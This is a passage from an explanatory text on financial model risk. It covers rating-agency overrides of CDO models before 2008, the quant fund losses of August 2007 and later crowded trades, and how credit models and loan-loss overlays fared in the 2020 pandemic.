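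MacKenzie and Spears found that Goldman Sachs estimated default probabilities and correlations for these CDOs from market prices, while other banks and the agencies used past defaults. Market prices can reflect bad news before anyone has missed a payment. Goldman got out of subprime and began betting against it late in 2006, and the table of write-downs lists no loss for it on mortgage CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that the different model may partly explain this, but they call it a hypothesis, and lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

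### Practitioners who knew the model's limits

MacKenzie and Spears disagree with a popular explanation of the crisis, that bankers believed in a formula they didn't understand. Their research, which they also report in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), draws on 114 interviews, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build financial models. Hindsight may have influenced opinions from after the crisis, so the researchers give most weight to five quants who had assessed the Gaussian copula beforehand. Four of the five were critical, including two who had made important contributions to the model. The fifth, the most junior, came closest to defending it, but he too said that it underestimated extreme events.

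The main complaint about the copula was easy to check. A pool has only one set of correlations, so the same correlation figure should fit the prices of all its tranches, but it never did. To match the market, traders had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. One quant said the copula was really an elaborate way to interpolate between known prices.

Quants kept using the copula because bonuses, risk checks and trading between banks depended on a shared model. A trader who sold a ten-year CDO wanted the whole expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. The bank's accountants would allow this only if they accepted the valuation, and they trusted the model that everyone else used. Risk controllers used the same model to check whether the trader had hedged the deal, or offset its risks with other trades. A quant who invented a better model would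 have seemed to hedge wrongly and might have lost money for years before being proved right. Traders at different banks also negotiated using the correlation implied by the copula, so both sides had to use it. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it only about a year later, because its competitors had.

Banks kept using the standard CDO model even after it visibly failed in 2005. In May of that year, S&P downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk, prices in the CDO market moved sharply, and on some days no correlation value could make the model fit them. The trouble passed, and the banks modified the model only when it failed more often in the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

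But these quants mostly worked on CDOs of corporate debt, where the losses were survivable. The ruinous losses were on mortgage CDOs, which banks often built in other departments with much less modelling. MacKenzie and Spears therefore trace the copula's part in the crisis through the rating agencies. Their interviews are good evidence that experts can see a model's faults and still have compelling reasons to use it, but weaker evidence about the investors who bought the mortgage CDOs. Coval and colleagues think those investors, and the regulators, did not realise how much the tranches magnified small errors.

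### Adjustments beyond the model

Rating committees at the agencies could override their models' results. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs to see how one leading agency, S&P, used this freedom. They measured the adjustment to each deal as the difference between the share of the CDO that received a AAA rating and the share that could be AAA according to the agency's main model.

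The published article reports that the agency often adjusted the AAA share upward, that deals with a smaller AAA share in the model got larger adjustments, and that deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. In Griffin and Tang's September 2009 working paper, which covers the same number of deals (issued between 1997 and 2007), 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

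| Deals, by AAA share in the model | Model's AAA share | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about zero | 85.3% |

On a $500 million deal in the lowest fifth, this means $347 million of AAA securities instead of $213 million. The lower tranches that protect the AAA investors shrink from 57.4% of the deal to 30.6%.

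The analysts also seem to have adjusted the figures to reach a target. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, structured deals of every kind typically had a AAA share of 70% to 85%. The adjustments brought the AAA share of even the weakest pools to roughly the bottom of that range.

Griffin and Tang tested for features that could have justified the adjustments, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy that the model leaves out. These and several other features did not explain the adjustments. Larger adjustments also predicted more downgrades, at least up to July 2009, which should not have happened if the analysts had been using sound information.

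A AAA rating is supposed to mean the same thing whatever is in the pool, so weaker pools would not excuse the adjustments, even if the adjusted deals would have done badly anyway. The model had allowed for a weak pool by giving it a small AAA tranche, and the adjustment undid this protection.

The working paper also describes a less visible departure from the agency's own default standards. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met the agency's standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average, which would have lowered their value by about a fifth.

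This comparison estimates how the model would have performed without the adjustments, which is seldom possible when people override a model. The unadjusted ratings would still have failed, though less badly, because they relied on correlations as low as 0.3 and default records from a boom. The adjustments were also not the main cause of the losses. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard College study of 735 mortgage CDOs, attributes the poor results primarily to low-quality loans from 2006 and 2007.

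### Why the adjustments went up

The banks that issued CDOs paid for the ratings, and in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products. The prospectus often made the sale conditional on a AAA rating. If an agency refused to give one, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially doubtful deal, and that the banker then got his AAA ratings with another agency's help.

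Economists distinguish two ways this can inflate ratings. In "rating shopping", the agencies are honest but the bank keeps only the most favourable opinions. In "rating catering", the agencies relax their standards to win the business. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) looked for evidence of each in ratings by Moody's and S&P.

Among 2,790 CDOs, tranches rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating, although investors had accepted lower yields on them. Ratings shopping alone would predict that tranches with two AAA ratings would be safer. Benmelech and Dlugosz did find that pattern in asset-backed securities, where tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues point out that those data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Both findings could hold for their own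 markets, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping explains the collapse, since more than 80% of their tranches had two or three ratings.

Griffin and colleagues also obtained the assumptions that both agencies had used for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30.3% on average, and their assumed correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences would change the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the two ratings were identical for 96.3% of the total value.

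The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two agencies' AAA figures. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own figure up by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions allowed 10% more, Moody's adjusted up by about 3.5%. The agencies said they worked independently, but a banker could tell each what the other was likely to accept.

Having two agencies with different models should have given investors some protection against a shared error. Investors who saw that the agencies' correlation estimates differed by more than half would have had good reason to doubt both. Instead, they saw two AAA ratings, because the analysts' adjustments had removed the disagreement. When the agencies later downgraded these deals, each made larger cuts to the deals it had originally considered riskier than the other agency had, which suggests that the first assessments contained real information.

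The agencies denied wrongdoing. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that regulators had found no evidence of the firm compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that there was little direct evidence of misconduct apart from a few embarrassing emails. Analysts may well have persuaded themselves that each adjustment was reasonable, but the pattern across hundreds of deals is harder to defend than any single adjustment.

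*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes close to separating judgement from the incentives behind it by comparing two departments of the same agency, one that rated new deals and one that monitored them afterwards. Their financial incentives differed, and the department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the pools, the time between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference, and the deals with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Both departments employed people who knew the business and could exercise judgement, so human judgement itself was probably not at fault. But when people override a model and their employer profits from a particular answer, they can easily leave investors worse off than a weak model would have alone.

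## Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, as the mortgage crisis spread, quantitative equity funds suffered record losses on ordinary US shares. Investors in mortgage securities lost money because the loans behind them were bad, but very little had happened to the companies whose shares these funds traded. Most of the price movements that caused the losses reversed within days.

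These investors were hedge funds, private funds that often invest with borrowed money. They were mostly quantitative, or "quant", funds, whose managers let statistical models choose the trades, and they were supposed to be market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys one group of shares and sells short another group of equal value, which means it borrows those shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If a fund buys $100 million of shares and shorts $100 million of others, it makes $2 million when the first group rises 3% and the second rises 1%. It also makes $2 million when the first group falls 7% and the second falls 9%. Its profit depends only on the gap between the two groups' returns, so a fall in the whole market should not hurt it.

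### Inferring hidden holdings from a simple rule

Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, and so do the banks that lend to them. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, got round this by simulating a trading rule simple enough for anyone to check and seeing on which days it lost money. Each day, the rule buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With N shares, the amount it puts into share i is:

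wᵢ = −(rᵢ − r̄)/N

Here rᵢ is the share's return yesterday and r̄ is the average return of all N shares. If three shares returned 4%, 1% and −2%, the average is 1%, so a fund following the rule shorts the first, buys an equal amount of the third and takes no position in the second.

The rule makes money when yesterday's price movements partly reverse, as they often do. A share may drop because someone needs cash quickly, and whoever buys it makes a small profit when the price recovers. But if a large fund spends several days selling the same shares, they keep falling, and anyone following the rule keeps buying them too early. Heavy losses are therefore a sign that someone may be closing a large portfolio.

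Khandani and Lo applied the rule to more than 3,600 US shares. The table shows the rule's returns for a fund that buys $1 of shares and shorts $1 for each $1 of its own capital, and for a fund that buys $4 and shorts $4 (leverage of 8:1). Monday's figures are the weekly totals minus the returns for the other four days.

| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
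| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The weekly totals are sums of the daily returns, which is correct for a fund that resets its positions to a fixed size each morning. Compounding the 8:1 returns gives a weekly loss of 5.5%. Either way, the weekly figure does not show that the fund lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days.

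The real losses were similar. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo quote, one of Highbridge's statistical funds was down 18% for the month by Wednesday, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday and fell only on Thursday, by 2.95%.

Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which the funds' risk models had treated as almost impossible. The simulated rule's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, measured by its daily swings in 2006. Khandani and Lo conclude, as Kay did from the Swiss franc, that the assumed distribution must have been wrong.

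### When the selling began

Khandani and Lo (2008), in a sequel also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, looked for evidence of the sellers in about 805 million trades. They ranked the companies in a broad share index by five signals that quant funds commonly use, such as a share's price relative to the company's book value and how much that price has risen over the past year. A fund that trades on such a signal holds positions in shares at both ends of the ranking. If several such funds are closing their positions, shares at both ends should trade unusually often.

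In early August, the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares. Before July, they had never explained as much as 5%. Shares were also getting harder to sell without moving the price. By the sequel's estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share price about as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July.

The sequel finds a first burst of selling on Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. The worst losses came on Wednesday 8 and Thursday 9 August, although trading linked to most of the signals was no heavier then than earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo suggest that some buyers had left. Many hedge funds had taken up market-making, which means standing ready to trade with people in a hurry to buy or sell. Unlike official market-makers, who must keep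 trading when prices move against them, hedge funds can stop at any time.

All this evidence is indirect. A simulated loss shows that prices kept moving in one direction, but not who was selling or why. Khandani and Lo estimated the 8:1 leverage by calculating how much a fund would have had to borrow to earn as much as before, after the rule's average daily return shrank from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. They had no lending records to check the estimate against, although they report that ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were common. In the 2007 paper, they remarked that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but they withdrew this in the sequel because even the funds involved may have seen only their own part of it.

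### How one sale could spread

Khandani and Lo propose that the trouble began with quant managers using similar signals. These managers study the same historical prices and company accounts, so they tend to find the same regularities, and many use the same few commercial programs to control risk, so they end up with similar holdings. By 2007 funds were investing a lot of money based on these regularities, with over $160 billion in the two relevant categories of one hedge fund database.

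Then one large portfolio came up for sale. The owner may have been a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that needed cash after losing money on mortgages in July. Mortgage securities were hard to sell by then, so the owner sold shares instead. Khandani and Lo consider this explanation likely, but they can't rule out that a few quant managers decided to borrow less and underestimated how crowded their trades were.

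Whatever the reason, the sale pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had shorted. The resulting losses raised those funds' leverage. For example, a fund with $100 million of capital and 8:1 leverage has $800 million of positions. If it loses $16 million, as the simulated fund did on Tuesday and Wednesday, its capital is $84 million and its leverage is about 9.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it must close $128 million of positions, or eight dollars for every dollar lost. Those trades move the same prices further and cause losses at other funds, which then have to close positions too.

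A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on borrowing. Suppose the first seller closes positions worth S, every dollar of positions closed costs the other funds d dollars, and each fund returns to its original leverage ℓ after a loss. The first sale costs the others dS, so they close ℓdS, which causes further losses, and so on. If ℓd is less than 1, the total is:

S + ℓdS + (ℓd)²S + … = S/(1 − ℓd)

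If d is 0.10, the funds together close 1.7 times the original amount when leverage is 4:1 and five times when it is 8:1. At 10:1, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or lenders relax their limits.

A comparison with 1998 supports the idea that crowding and borrowing had made the strategy fragile by 2007. Russia defaulted on some of its debt that August, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after huge losses on bonds. Many funds had to sell quickly then too, but the simulated share-trading rule showed no sign of stress.

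### Similar models and a shared market

Firms can fail together because their models are alike, or because one firm's sales change prices for the others in the same market. Khandani and Lo isolate the second cause with a thought experiment. Every US security has an identification code called a CUSIP. Suppose several large funds buy all the shares with odd codes and short all those with even codes. Whether a code is odd or even is unrelated to how the company will perform. But if one fund suddenly closes its positions, the others lose money, and so does an ordinary investor who owns the shares with prime-numbered codes.

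Conversely, two banks that use the same faulty default model will both lose money when borrowers stop paying, even if they lend in different towns and never trade with each other.

Both effects seem to have contributed to the losses in August 2007. Similar models led the funds to similar holdings, and one fund's sales caused losses at the others through market prices. The Friday rebound suggests that the models' assessments of individual shares were not badly wrong, since prices would probably not have jumped back if investors had learned something lasting about the companies. Khandani and Lo therefore conclude that the week is little evidence against quantitative investing. Lo had an interest in that conclusion as chief scientist of an investment firm, but the rebound is good evidence for this part of the argument.

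The same evidence counts against the funds' risk models, which estimated future losses from a history of price swings that included no episode of many such funds selling at once. The funds' own trading had probably made that history look even safer, because buying shares that have fallen and shorting those that have risen dampens price swings. The low volatility then seemed to justify more borrowing. Danielsson makes a similar point, that measured risk falls while actual risk builds up, but here the funds measuring the risk were also adding to it.

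It is harder to tell how similar the funds' models were. Tuesday and Wednesday's losses fell almost entirely on quant funds, and the trading records link the selling to standard quant signals, which points to a common cause. But Khandani and Lo didn't see any fund's model, and the role they assign to shared risk software is a plausible guess.

Funds whose forecasting errors are uncorrelated can still lose money at the same time if they own the same shares. Giving each trader a different model (or a different language model) reduces this risk only if the traders then hold different positions.

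### Cutting positions or holding on

By Wednesday evening, many managers had to decide whether to cut their positions. Cutting meant overriding rules like Khandani and Lo's, under which a fund buys more of a share the next day if it keeps falling, so large losses lead to larger bets in the same direction. But some funds cut because their lenders' limits or their own loss limits required it, so those cuts hardly reflected a new judgement about the model. Khandani and Lo had no records showing which funds cut by choice, which were forced to, and which kept their positions.

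The simulated returns at least allow a comparison of the choices. The table follows a fund that starts Tuesday with $100 million and leverage of 8:1. The fund keeps its positions at the same size until it cuts them, and the figures ignore trading costs.

| Decision | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Hold all positions | $96 million |
| Halve them after Wednesday's close | $90 million |
| Close them after Wednesday's close | $84 million |
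| Halve them after Thursday's close | $84 million |
| Close them after Thursday's close | $73 million |

Holding on gives the best result, but only because prices recovered on Friday. If Friday had been as bad as Thursday, the fund that held on would have had $61 million left and leverage of about 13:1, and its lenders might well have closed its positions. Nobody could be sure on Wednesday that the losses were temporary. Two Bear Stearns funds had collapsed in June on mortgage investments, and waiting would not have saved them. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut positions both prudent and disastrous.

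For the other funds it was simply harmful. They attribute Thursday's losses largely to many managers reducing risk at the same time, each for sensible reasons. The market-makers who withdrew were probably protecting themselves in the same way, and their withdrawal left the remaining sellers with fewer buyers.

Investors with spare cash were in a much better position. In the sequel's simulation, positions opened on Wednesday and Thursday under the same rule and held for five days earned 8.2% and 9.0%, respectively, without the extra borrowing. Khandani and Lo think that such new investors may have helped reverse the price moves on Friday, though the selling may also have ended on its own.

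Whether an intervention helped depended on its timing and on who could afford it. A fund that closed its positions on Monday protected itself at the expense of the rest, much as the quickest banks did when Archegos failed. Most funds that cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday and missed the rebound helped neither themselves nor the system. Investors who bought on those days helped both, but a fund at its borrowing limit could not buy.

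The funds could have made the episode milder by borrowing less beforehand. Khandani and Lo explain why the funds were unlikely to agree to do this. If everyone else borrows less, crowded trades become safer, and each manager can earn more than competitors by borrowing a little extra.

### Crowded trades since 2007

Something similar happened in the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Investors Ditch Misfiring Quant Trade Losing Billions* (2020) reports that rigid risk controls made many market-neutral funds cut their borrowing at the worst point of that year's market fall, which left them unprepared for the rebound. They were down nearly 5% by July. Unlike in 2007, the whole market had fallen first, and the models' signals had also stopped working.

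The evidence for 2025 is thin. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan says hedge funds hit by worst drawdown since April* described losses after the start of the Iran war as the largest since the turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025, and attributed them to investors' exits from crowded trades. The hardest-hit quant funds were trend-followers, which buy what has been rising, almost the opposite of the simulated rule. In July, CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that crowded trades had cut quant funds' gains for the year from 14.4% to 10.8% in about two weeks. Both reports mention 2025 only for comparison and don't explain what happened then.

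The losses of autumn 2026 look more like those of 2007. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* calls October the worst month for many funds since the pandemic began. It focuses particularly on multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among teams that are supposed to trade independently. Many of these funds make a team start selling once it has lost 5%, and may close the team at 7.5%. At 8:1 leverage, a team loses 5% if its purchases do just 1.25% worse than its short positions. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) quotes the head of the quant fund Engineers Gate, who told clients that in times of stress such funds repeatedly rush to exit the same positions at the same time, which makes the losses worse.

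Sources agree less about the effect on the wider market. According to Hindustan Times, hedge funds did not cause the sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, because they had little left to sell by then. Goldman Sachs thinks their selling added to the recent turmoil, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026). In June, a fund executive argued in Bloomberg's *Worries Grow That Hedge Fund Crowding May Amplify Risk in Crisis* that close monitoring has made a concentrated collapse much less likely, but accepted that crowding and leverage need watching.

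Crowded trades and automatic loss limits clearly still exist. It is less clear that forced selling caused as much of the damage in 2026 as it did in 2007. Technology shares, French government debt and credit markets were all in trouble that October, so funds with similar investments would have lost money together even if none had been forced to sell. In 2007, the calm in the wider market on the first two days and the rebound on the fourth made it possible to distinguish the effect of the selling from that of bad news.

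## Credit models and loan-loss provisions in the 2020 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, and millions of people lost their jobs within weeks. A credit model fitted on earlier recessions would have predicted a surge in defaults. But governments also topped up people's incomes and let many of them skip loan payments, and defaults on most kinds of loan did not surge. Many lenders' models probably predicted too many defaults in 2020, whereas lenders in 2007 had expected too few.

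### What banks in Britain reported

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. The Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) covers 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse. *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021) puts the share reporting an improvement at 8%, or about two banks.

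These figures support only limited conclusions. The banks assessed their own models, and they could call an effect small or large but gave no error rates or losses. Each bank counted once, whatever its size, so the figures don't show how much lending the nine banks did. Each bank also gave one answer for all its machine learning, which might include programs for detecting money laundering, answering customers and assessing loans. A bank whose chatbot worked poorly could therefore have given the same answer as one whose default model was failing. The Bank of England wanted more research on how much the affected models mattered.

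The published results don't show whether the models had become too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) think the likely causes were rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, which forced banks to recalibrate their traditional models too. If they are right, any method fitted to pre-pandemic data would have had the same trouble, not just machine learning. Half of the banks still expected machine learning to become more important to their business.

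Bholat and colleagues also warn that banks that buy the same model from one supplier could make the same mistakes. Smaller banks were turning to outside suppliers more often. But the researchers had no data on which banks shared a model, so the nine banks that had problems in the same summer may have had nothing in common except the pandemic.

### When job losses stopped predicting defaults

The United States has better data on borrowers. Unemployment there was 3.5% just before the pandemic and reached a record 14.8% in April 2020. Suppose a lender has fitted a default model, with invented numbers, on years when unemployment (u, in percent) was between 4 and 10:

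log-odds of default = −4.5 + 0.2u

The model gives a 2.4% chance of default when unemployment is 4%, 7.6% when it is 10%, and 17.7% when it is 14.8%. The last figure is an extrapolation, like the one for the applicant with twenty credit applications. It also depends on the assumption that people who lose their jobs miss payments as often as they used to, but state support had changed that. Even a lender with perfect data on unemployment up to 15% could therefore have got the wrong answer.

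In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) used a large random sample of American credit files and found that delinquency, the share of households behind on their debts, did not rise between April and June 2020. Among households with low credit scores, it fell for car loans and credit cards, although it had not changed in the same months of 2019. Research cited in a Philadelphia Fed brief (2024) covered a longer period and found that mortgage and car loan delinquencies rose in the 2008 recession but fell in the pandemic. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, almost 12 million Americans went into foreclosure in the earlier crisis. In the pandemic, foreclosures all but stopped.

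This is a very clear case of concept drift, because the relation between unemployment and missed payments changed sign. It is weaker evidence that models make confident errors, because a model that gave each borrower a 17.7% chance of default had not ruled out that any one of them would repay. The error is visible only in the total. A forecast of 17,700 defaults among 100,000 borrowers would be badly wrong if only 2,000 defaulted.

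The relation did not reverse everywhere. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) cites a study of loans made through online marketplaces, where the probability of default rose from 5.6% before the pandemic to 7.9% during it. Congress required payment holidays only for federally backed mortgages and federal student loans, and other lenders could choose whether to offer them. That may be why these borrowers did worse, though the figures alone can't show it.

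### How payment holidays hid information from credit scores

Lenders also use credit scores, which depend on the borrower's own record and not on the unemployment rate. The score in Kowalik and colleagues' data predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, and a higher score means a lower risk. The average household score had been flat at around 712, but it rose by seven points from March to September 2020, in the worst labour market since the Depression. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, a comparable rise took three years.

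| Position in the distribution of scores | Score in December 2019 | Rise after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 534 | 16 points |
| 25th percentile | 650 | 9 points |
| Median | 732 | 5.5 points |
| 75th percentile | 792 | 3 points |
| 95th percentile | 824 | almost none |

A lender using both kinds of model would therefore have seen the unemployment model predict many more defaults while the credit scores implied slightly fewer.

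One reason for the rise was a change in reporting. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, explain that lenders can normally report a borrower on a payment holiday as past due. The CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March 2020, required them to report such accounts as "current". A homeowner who had stopped paying with the lender's permission therefore looked the same in the credit file as one who paid every month.

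Kowalik and colleagues measured how much information this removed. They looked for households whose mortgage was officially current but whose balance had not fallen for three months, a sign of missed payments. By September 2020, this was true of about 5.2% of households with one mortgage, and about 10% of those in the lowest quarter of credit scores. Missing a first quarter of payments lowered a household's credit score by about one point in 2020, compared with 11 to 14 points in 2019.

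Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports New York Fed figures showing that the scores of homeowners who took payment relief rose by 14 points on average, twice as much as those of other mortgage borrowers. Kowalik and colleagues compared households with similar starting scores and found that those who had stopped paying did worse by 1.5 to 4.8 points over six months. The two results are probably compatible, because people who asked for relief tended to have low scores to begin with, and low scores were rising fastest with or without relief.

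Researchers disagree about how much of the overall rise came from payment holidays. Goodman and colleagues think the holidays were largely responsible. Kowalik and colleagues give more weight to falling credit card balances, as people spent less and used government money to pay off their cards. They point out that households with an unpaid but "current" mortgage made up less than 2% of the sample. If each had lost 13 points, the average rise between March and June would have been 4.14 points instead of 4.4.

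That calculation leaves out student loans, which the government had paused automatically. Goodman and colleagues consider these loans important, especially for people with low scores. Lower card balances account for only 30 to 45% of the rise. Neither paper settles the question, but both conclude that the scores had become less reliable for borrowers on payment holidays. A lender can lose money on individual borrowers in that group regardless of their effect on the average score.

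The reporting rule is also a better example of a common cause than anything in the British survey. It changed the credit files that lenders across the country relied on, all at the same time, so lenders with quite different models would have had the same blind spot.

However, lenders don't seem to have trusted the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues report that applicants in the lowest quarter of scores became much less likely to get new credit, and banks said they had tightened their standards. If lenders had taken the scores at face value, approval should have become easier to get. Their caution in effect overrode the scores, but its benefit is hard to measure. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, an essay from the St. Louis Fed, dates the increase in late card payments to the end of 2021. Until then, default rates had been unusually low, consistent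 with the higher scores.

Payment holidays also hid which borrowers would have defaulted, which modellers need to know to build the next model. A borrower who pays nothing for seven months would normally count as a default but counts as a success in the 2020 records, so a model fitted on those records could learn that losing a job has little effect on default. Breeden, who works for a modelling firm, reports that most lenders have since either left out 2020 and 2021 or included them unadjusted as noise. A model fitted without those years still has no data from a recession with generous state support.

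Breeden proposes splitting the log-odds of default into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F depends on the age of the loan (a), G on when the lender made it (v), and H on the calendar date (t). H captures the effects of the pandemic and the relief programmes on all borrowers in a given month. The modeller then holds F and H fixed and fits the credit score to the differences that remain between borrowers. This should prevent borrowers from appearing more creditworthy just because state support helped them pay. But the modeller can measure H only after the month has passed, so a lender entering a new crisis would still have to guess it.

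### Setting money aside for expected losses

Banks must cover expected losses before borrowers default, which makes a wrong forecast expensive straight away. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that came into use in 2018, a bank sets aside a provision for the losses it expects on its loans. The provision reduces the bank's profit and so the capital it has to absorb other losses. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

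expected loss = amount owed × probability of default × share lost after a default

If a loan's risk has not risen much since the bank made it (Stage 1), the bank counts defaults expected over the next 12 months. Once the risk has risen significantly, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank must count defaults expected over the loan's remaining life. Banks must also consider forward-looking information, usually by weighting several economic scenarios, as the Lehman analysts did with house prices.

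Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to restaurants. Its model puts their probability of default over the next year at 3%, and the bank usually loses 40% of the debt when a borrower defaults. The government then closes all restaurants. Because the restaurants are on payment holidays, the model's data show no missed payments, and its estimate stays at 3%.

The bank's risk staff propose an overlay. To size it, they take the restaurants' accounts, assume six months of much lower sales and count how many firms would run out of cash. They conclude that 15% would default within a year and another 10% later in the life of the loans.

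| Estimate | Calculation | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | €100m × 3% × 40% | €1.2 million |
| Staff estimate, next 12 months | €100m × 15% × 40% | €6.0 million |
| Staff estimate, whole life of the loans | €100m × 25% × 40% | €10.0 million |

If the loans stay in Stage 1, the overlay is €4.8 million, the difference between the first two rows. A committee of risk and finance managers checks and approves the method, ideally with a review date and a condition for removing the overlay. If 15% of the restaurants default that year, the provision covers the loss. If support payments keep the default rate to 4%, the bank loses only €1.6 million. It can then release whatever it no longer needs for the surviving loans, which adds to that year's profit.

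An overlay can also be negative. A bank using the unemployment model above would have seen its expected default rate jump from 2.4% to 17.7%, and its staff might have subtracted most of the increase because the government was replacing people's wages. That adjustment would have been sound in 2020 but badly wrong in 2008.

### What the European Central Bank found

In November 2022 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 51 of them how they were providing for risks missing from their data, and it repeated the exercise a year later. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that overlays became widespread during the pandemic and remained so. They made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on performing loans (loans that borrowers are still repaying), with no visible decline between the end of 2020 and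 the end of 2023. Banks kept facing new risks, such as the energy shortage, inflation and higher interest rates, so their need for overlays did not fall as many people had expected it to when new data came in.

The ECB thinks overlays are the best available method for such risks. It argues that forcing a new risk into a statistical model without enough data damages the model, and that a bank that ignores the risk will set aside too little for losses. Between 12% and 21% of banks, depending on the risk, relied mainly on older models that would reflect the risk only through its effect on the whole economy. The ECB objects that a trade war could bankrupt exporters without reducing national output.

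The default formula from earlier shows how averaging unemployment across regions can understate defaults. If unemployment is 4% in one region and 14% in another of equal size, the formula gives default rates of 2.4% and 15.4%, which average 8.9%. A bank that puts the average unemployment rate of 9% into the same formula gets only 6.3%. The curve gets steeper as unemployment rises over this range, so the extra defaults in the high-unemployment region outnumber those avoided in the other.

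Many banks' overlays were poorly made. A third of banks lacked a sound process and relied too much on purely subjective judgement, and 44% did not clearly describe who was responsible for what. At about half, overlays did not affect which loans moved to Stage 2. In the restaurant example, such a bank would set aside €6 million when the rules called for €10 million. Like the ECB, the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England raised concerns about overlays in late 2023, according to the Risk.net article *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*.

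Banks with higher profits before provisions had also set aside more through overlays, but the amounts their models calculated showed no such link. The ECB reads this as a sign of earnings management, in which a bank adds to its overlay in a good year and releases it in a bad one so that its reported profits look steadier than they are. The evidence compares 51 banks on one date, and there could be an innocent explanation. For example, banks with riskier customers may charge them more and also have more reason to set money aside. But the rating agencies' upward adjustments to mortgage securities had also followed commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily check a bank's reasons for an overlay.

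The ECB did not test whether overlays brought provisions closer to the losses that followed. It reports that banks with weak practices had lower provisions, and it treats this as a fault. A supervisor has good reason to prefer caution, but a larger provision isn't necessarily more accurate, particularly after a year in which many borrowers did far better than expected from the unemployment figures. A proper test would compare each bank's provision, with and without the overlay, to the actual losses on the same loans. The results for 2020 would still be hard to interpret, because losses depended so heavily on how long government support payments continued.

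### A randomised test of lenders' discretion

Better evidence on human judgement comes from ordinary lending. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers to assess, and many needed the Credit2B report to get a loan approved.

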